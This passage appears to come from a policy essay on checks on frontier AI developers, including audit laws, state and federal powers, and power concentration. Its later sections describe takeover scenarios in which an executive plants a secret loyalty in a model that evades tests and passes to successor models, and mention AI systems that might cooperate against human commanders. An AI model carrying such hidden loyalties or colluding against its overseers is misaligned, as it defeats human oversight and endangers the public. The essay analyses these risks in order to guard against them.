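Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

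The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. If the framework requires 20 tests before each launch, for example, the auditor must report whether the developer ran them but need not say whether 20 was enough. The auditor also has no power to stop a launch. The developer removes trade secrets and anything that could endanger security from the report, then publishes it and sends it to the state. The developer must keep a copy of the full version, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it.

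Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois audit law. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that it relies on an auditing profession that does not exist yet. For the first few years, many qualified auditors will presumably be former employees of the companies they audit.

The White House accord of 29 September, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, relies on similar outside auditors. No law backs them, although Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

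Those standards may not stay voluntary. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress did that, companies outside the accord could have to follow rules that six of the industry's largest companies wrote among themselves.

Earlier in September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a dangerous model months before an annual auditor arrived. But they would depend on the company's goodwill for daily access, and might come to share its outlook, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

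| Checker | Who picks | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California verification organisation | The company, if it wants one, from a list the state approves | The company may pay, at market rates | The company can stop hiring it; the state can suspend its approval |
| Illinois auditor | The company | The company | The company can hire someone else the next year |
| External auditor under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
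| Embedded evaluator | Presumably the company | Presumably the company or an outside funder | Presumably the company, since the pledge is voluntary |

None of these checkers is much help to a president who wants to punish a critic. The larger danger is that they will be lenient with the companies that hire them.

The same arrangement exists in credit rating, where a company that sells bonds chooses and pays the agency that grades them. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors for its corporate ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades. Once it charged them too, its grades rose to Moody's level, and the increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker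 credit. Banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does, would not remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient, because the auditor still wants to be hired next year.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that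 a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also involved a quantity that a second person could check by measuring it again with the same instrument. But two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, and when they do, repeating the audit won't reveal who was careless.

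Choosing auditors by lottery would suit AI audits because neither developers nor officials would make the choice. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, while an official can send a hostile one to a company that criticised the president. A random draw from a list of qualified firms, with audits funded by a levy on all large developers, prevents both as long as nobody controls the list. If only two or three firms qualified, though, a developer would have a good chance of drawing one it already knew well.

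### States as a counterweight

States are harder for a president to control than auditors or agencies, because state officials answer to different voters. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three have essentially created a national framework without federal action.

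State powers are most useful when federal officials do too little. The Illinois law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a federal official quietly dropped an investigation into an accident at a friendly company, Illinois officials would still have a report. They could send it to the state legislature, although the public could not obtain it through a freedom-of-information request.

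States can do much less about federal overreach. Illinois could not have put Fable 5 back online in June, because a state can't cancel a federal export control. It could at most have supported Anthropic in court.

States can also misuse their own powers. Missouri's attorney general demanded records from four companies over chatbots' opinions of Trump, and he needed nobody's agreement to do it. If each of the 50 state attorneys general had just a 2% chance a year of making such a demand for political reasons, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

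1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Attorneys general of the same party often act together, so the demands would probably come in clusters. Most would leave a developer with legal fees but wouldn't force its product off the market. Illinois also has a stronger power. From January 2027, a large developer may not build, offer or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement that contains whatever information the state's emergency agency requires. This resembles a registration more than a licence, but an official could still make trouble for a critic by repeatedly calling its statement incomplete.

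### The federal effort to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court, and he singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them, and called for a draft federal law to replace the state laws. The White House later proposed a national framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed in July as not yet enacted.

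An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example because it burdens trade between states too heavily. The trade argument is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a version of it from pork producers, who argued that California's rules on pig pens controlled farms in other states.

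Withholding broadband money may be more effective than suing, because a state can lose the money without a trial over its AI law. A legislator who wants to regulate developers then has to weigh the bill against internet connections for rural voters. The administration also chooses which states to sue, so it could enforce selectively, pursuing states with opposing governors and overlooking similar laws elsewhere. The order's concern about burdens on developers is legitimate, though, and its criticism of one Colorado law does not show that the administration chooses targets for political reasons.

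### Arguments for one national rule

The usual argument for a single rule is that it costs developers less. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork of state laws, and each law adds to a developer's fixed costs. If 20 states each required their own annual audit at $1 million, a developer would pay $20 million a year for 20 audits of much the same records.

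So far the state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's verification scheme is supposed to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois will let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard if it also requires independent audits, but not by following another state's law. If states accepted one another's audits, developers would get much of the savings expected from a national rule.

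Leaving regulation to the states has drawbacks besides cost. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the country. A voter in Ohio who thinks California's rules are too strict can't vote against the people who wrote them. States also lack the intelligence agencies' secret information about attackers, and an emergency management agency used to handling floods may struggle to judge how well a model can hack. Illinois accepted part of this reasoning when it barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

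A national rule would also leave fewer officials able to harass a developer. But if it abolished state enforcement, everyone would depend on one federal agency. A president could use that agency against a critic or have it ignore a friend, and no state could step in.

Congress could adopt one set of rules and still divide enforcement. State attorneys general already enforce the federal law on children's online privacy alongside the FTC, and a federal AI law could use the same arrangement. It could also keep private auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on independent verification.

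A law could divide enforcement powers according to how much damage they can do. Any enforcer could demand documents or sue for a fine, since a company can contest a fine before paying it. Taking a model off the market would require the approval of two parties, such as a federal official and an independent technical panel. In an emergency, the official could order the removal alone, but the order would lapse after perhaps five days unless the panel agreed. A vindictive official could still cause five days of losses, and the panel would need members whom neither the president nor the developers had chosen.

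## Would weaker enforcement leave power less concentrated?

A law that stops a vindictive official from switching off a critic's model can also stop an honest official from acting against a developer that is becoming too powerful. Some researchers worry more about the powerful developer. They argue that without a public body able to intervene, a few developers, or a government allied with one, could use AI to gain power that nobody could check or take back.

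### How leaders could stop needing people

Leaders depend on other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. In October 1973, Nixon ordered his Attorney General to fire the prosecutor investigating him. An AI system trained to obey Nixon would have sent the dismissal letter at once. The Attorney General resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official obeyed, but the resignations turned much of Congress and the public against the president.

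*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could free leaders from this dependence. The project to build the first atomic bomb employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. If AI did most of that work, a small group could carry out a huge plan without persuading anyone else it was a good idea. Voters would lose influence too. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and employed, because workers pay taxes. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax, officials would have more reason to please those companies.

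Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Company leaders need boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could do much of these people's work.

Access to the best systems could narrow at the same time. Developers already use some models internally without releasing them. If one developer's AI learned to do AI research, it could help build a better successor, which would do the research faster still. This feedback, called an intelligence explosion, could put that developer far ahead of its rivals. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

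*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use these advantages to take control of a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey only him. Insiders at a developer could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone who might resist. Or an executive could build models secretly loyal to her.

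A secret loyalty would resemble the "poison" that the government feared Anthropic might hide in Claude, because tests could miss it until a rare situation triggered it. The executive might choose a constitutional crisis as the trigger. Her model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor by helping to train it. Years later, the army might buy a descendant of the model to run its drones, and when the crisis came, the drones would obey the executive. She might not need many of them, because a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

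All this is speculative. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and an army might refuse to deploy systems that it can't inspect. But the question of who decides what a military model will refuse has already come up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its army does, but whoever sets a model's refusals would hold a check that thousands of officers now share.

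A public body could interrupt these steps by inspecting models before the army relied on them and holding back any that failed. Private auditors can look for a hidden loyalty only if the company gives them access, and the auditors that Illinois will require have no power to stop a launch.

The public body could have plenty of power and still fall under a developer's influence if it relied on that developer for advice. 80,000 Hours imagines the US government putting all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give the company 60% of the computing power used for AI in the country, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and he gives up.

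80,000 Hours also concedes that more government oversight could make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier.

### The case for wide access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is safer to spread AI widely and strengthen society's defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity, will take decades to transform society because organisations change slowly. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on publishing model weights.

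Their main objection is that such policies create single points of failure. If licensing leaves one supplier, and hospitals, banks and power companies all use its model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it against all of them. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If those customers were divided equally among six models, a flaw in one would expose a sixth of them. Restricting who may build models also means that only researchers at a few companies have the access needed to study how models fail.

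Six models might still share a flaw. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways. She suggests that the AI systems running rival armies might even cooperate against their human commanders.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the user is marketing a product or stealing passwords, but an email filter can catch the message when it arrives. They add a precedent in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained most, partly because they could run the tools with full access to their own systems. But the transition was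 rough, and for a while teenagers could take down major websites.

They also doubt that restrictions would stay modest. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a government that wanted to keep an ability out of reach would have to restrict open models, then online access, then perhaps research. They see the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an early example of such control.

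These defences work best against outsiders. An email filter protects a bank from a thief, but it does nothing if the person misusing AI commands the army or runs the company that supplies the filter. For dangers inside an institution, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations making a system prove itself in minor jobs before giving it important ones. That would catch a clumsy system but not a secretly loyal one, which would do the minor jobs perfectly. They reply that defenders can examine a model's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. This is plausible but unproven for a loyalty that a skilled developer hid on purpose.

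They acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, harder to control. They would still pursue open release, but cautiously, and stay ready to change course. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) takes a similar view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He wants developers to use their AIs to check other developers' AIs, and would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of human extinction.

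### Government as the main danger

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about officials than about executives. Its paper *Misalignment by design* argues that AI makes it much cheaper to monitor, classify and manage people. If an analyst cost $100 to review one person's records and an AI system cost ten cents, AI would cut the cost of reviewing 250 million people from $25 billion to $25 million, and an agency could do it every month.

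The institute also warns that governments steer AI through subsidies, contracts and guidance that never appear as formal regulations. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term worked this way. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews argues that the fusion of government with dominant companies is the most imminent risk. He would forbid federal subsidies for favoured technologies, ban AI in warrantless surveillance and have agencies use less AI. He would leave private harms to contracts, insurance and the courts.

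Cutting back the government's own AI would block the most direct route to a coup, because a president would have no automated army to misuse. But the cuts would be hard to sustain if rival armies automated. Crews's remedies for private power are weaker. Lawsuits work only after the harm and only against someone who still obeys judges, and a company executive who controlled the systems that courts and police depend on would have little to fear from a damages award.

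### One national project or several?

Some people would go beyond regulation and have the government own the developers. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs can't be trusted with a weapon like AI. Adam Thierer opposed both central control and public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

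The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which the research organisation Forethought examined what would change if the West's competing developers merged into a single project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

- Racing. One project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would feel less pressure to skip safety work. But rivals also expose each other's failures. Pooling chips might widen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later, unless China responded by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.
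- Security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more valuable target, so thieves would try harder.
- Power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, and the project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, because there is only one president to deal with.

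Forethought concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stressed how unsure it was. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

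Forethought disputes the claim, sometimes made by supporters of a merger, that rising training costs will make one happen anyway. If a training run costs $10 billion and the market for the result is worth $25 billion, two companies can each pay for a training run, take half the market and still make a profit.

A merged project could have safeguards, such as a rule that it only train and test models and let private companies adapt them and sell access. But a monopoly wouldn't lose customers by withholding its models, as a company with competitors would. It would share them only because the rule required it, and the people who controlled the project could change the rule.

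Keeping several competing AI projects also requires enforcement. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, rivals could never fall much more than a year behind. The leader would be unlikely to agree to this voluntarily. Weak enforcement could therefore produce the monopoly that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid, although the evidence on capture suggests that strong enforcement can also create one.

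### Which assumptions decide the answer?

The disagreement comes down largely to three predictions.

| Prediction | Favours a public body that can stop developers | Favours narrow powers and wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI improves faster than courts, voters and defenders can react | Institutions have decades to adapt |
| Lead | One developer gets years ahead | Rivals stay within months |
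| Removal | Executives are harder to remove than officials | Officials are harder to remove than executives |

Expert forecasts of how fast AI will advance are unreliable. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Those answers are 69 years apart, though the questions are nearly the same. More recently, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence "is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research. Meta has a commercial interest in AI, though Wang was calling for a change of course. Slow adoption across the economy would be only partly reassuring, because a coup needs control of an army and perhaps a few ministries, and could happen before places like hospitals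 adopt AI.

The two sides largely agree that the leading AI developer's lead is small today, but disagree about whether it would stay small. Cotra puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes possible outcomes ranging from competitors soon catching up to the first project becoming a de facto world government.

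A calculation shows how much the length of the lead matters. Suppose a company earns 1% of the world's income and doubles its earnings every year, while everyone else's earnings grow by 3% a year. The company would out-earn the rest of the world combined in about seven years. If rivals caught up after six months and everyone then grew at the same rate, its share of the world's income would stay at about 1.4%.

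Whether officials or executives are easier to remove depends on who is trying. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, point out that people can vote out a government and challenge its laws, but have no such power over AI companies. Even a board can struggle to remove an executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. But a customer can leave a company at any time, while a voter may have to wait four years to vote out a president, who, unlike any executive so far, also commands soldiers.

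Those checks weaken if AI replaces the people they depend on. An election removes a president only if officials and soldiers obey the winner, and staff can keep a chief executive in the job or force one out only while the company needs them.

Differences in these predictions explain why reasonable people disagree so widely. Suppose a body with power to stop developers would halve the chance that a company seizes control, but raise the chance that officials do so by one percentage point. The body would reduce the total danger only if the company's chance was already above 2%. Someone who expects slow progress and close competition might put that chance at 0.1%, and would think the body added 20 times as much danger as it removed. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might put it at 10%, and would want the body urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates altogether because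 there is no record of similar events to base them on.

### Powers that both sides can accept

Some measures help whichever prediction is right. 80,000 Hours supports making developers disclose more about their systems and protecting whistleblowers, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. A duty to publish a model's abilities, risk assessments and intended behaviour gives officials no power to shut anything down. If it applies to every developer, it also leaves little room to harass one of them, as does a standard set of supervisors' questions. Crews would be harder to persuade because he fears that reporting duties burden small companies most, but exempting those companies would meet much of his objection.

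Whistleblower protection works against companies and governments alike. An engineer could report an order to hide a loyalty in a model, and an army officer could report an order to make a weapon obey one politician. But it gets weaker as AI replaces staff. If hiding a loyalty takes 20 engineers, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If AI does most of the work and only two engineers know, the chance rises to 81%. Outside auditors who can test the models directly would then matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures that both camps accept, and note that the federal government has done little about any of them.

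Once someone reports a hidden loyalty, someone must also have the power to withdraw the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extraordinary intervention don't rule this out. They are most wary of measures that act on predicted harm, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal government. A court order against a developer caught hiding a loyalty would do none of these. People who expect an intelligence explosion would still want officials to be able to act on suspicion, because the model might already be running the army by the time a court had proof.
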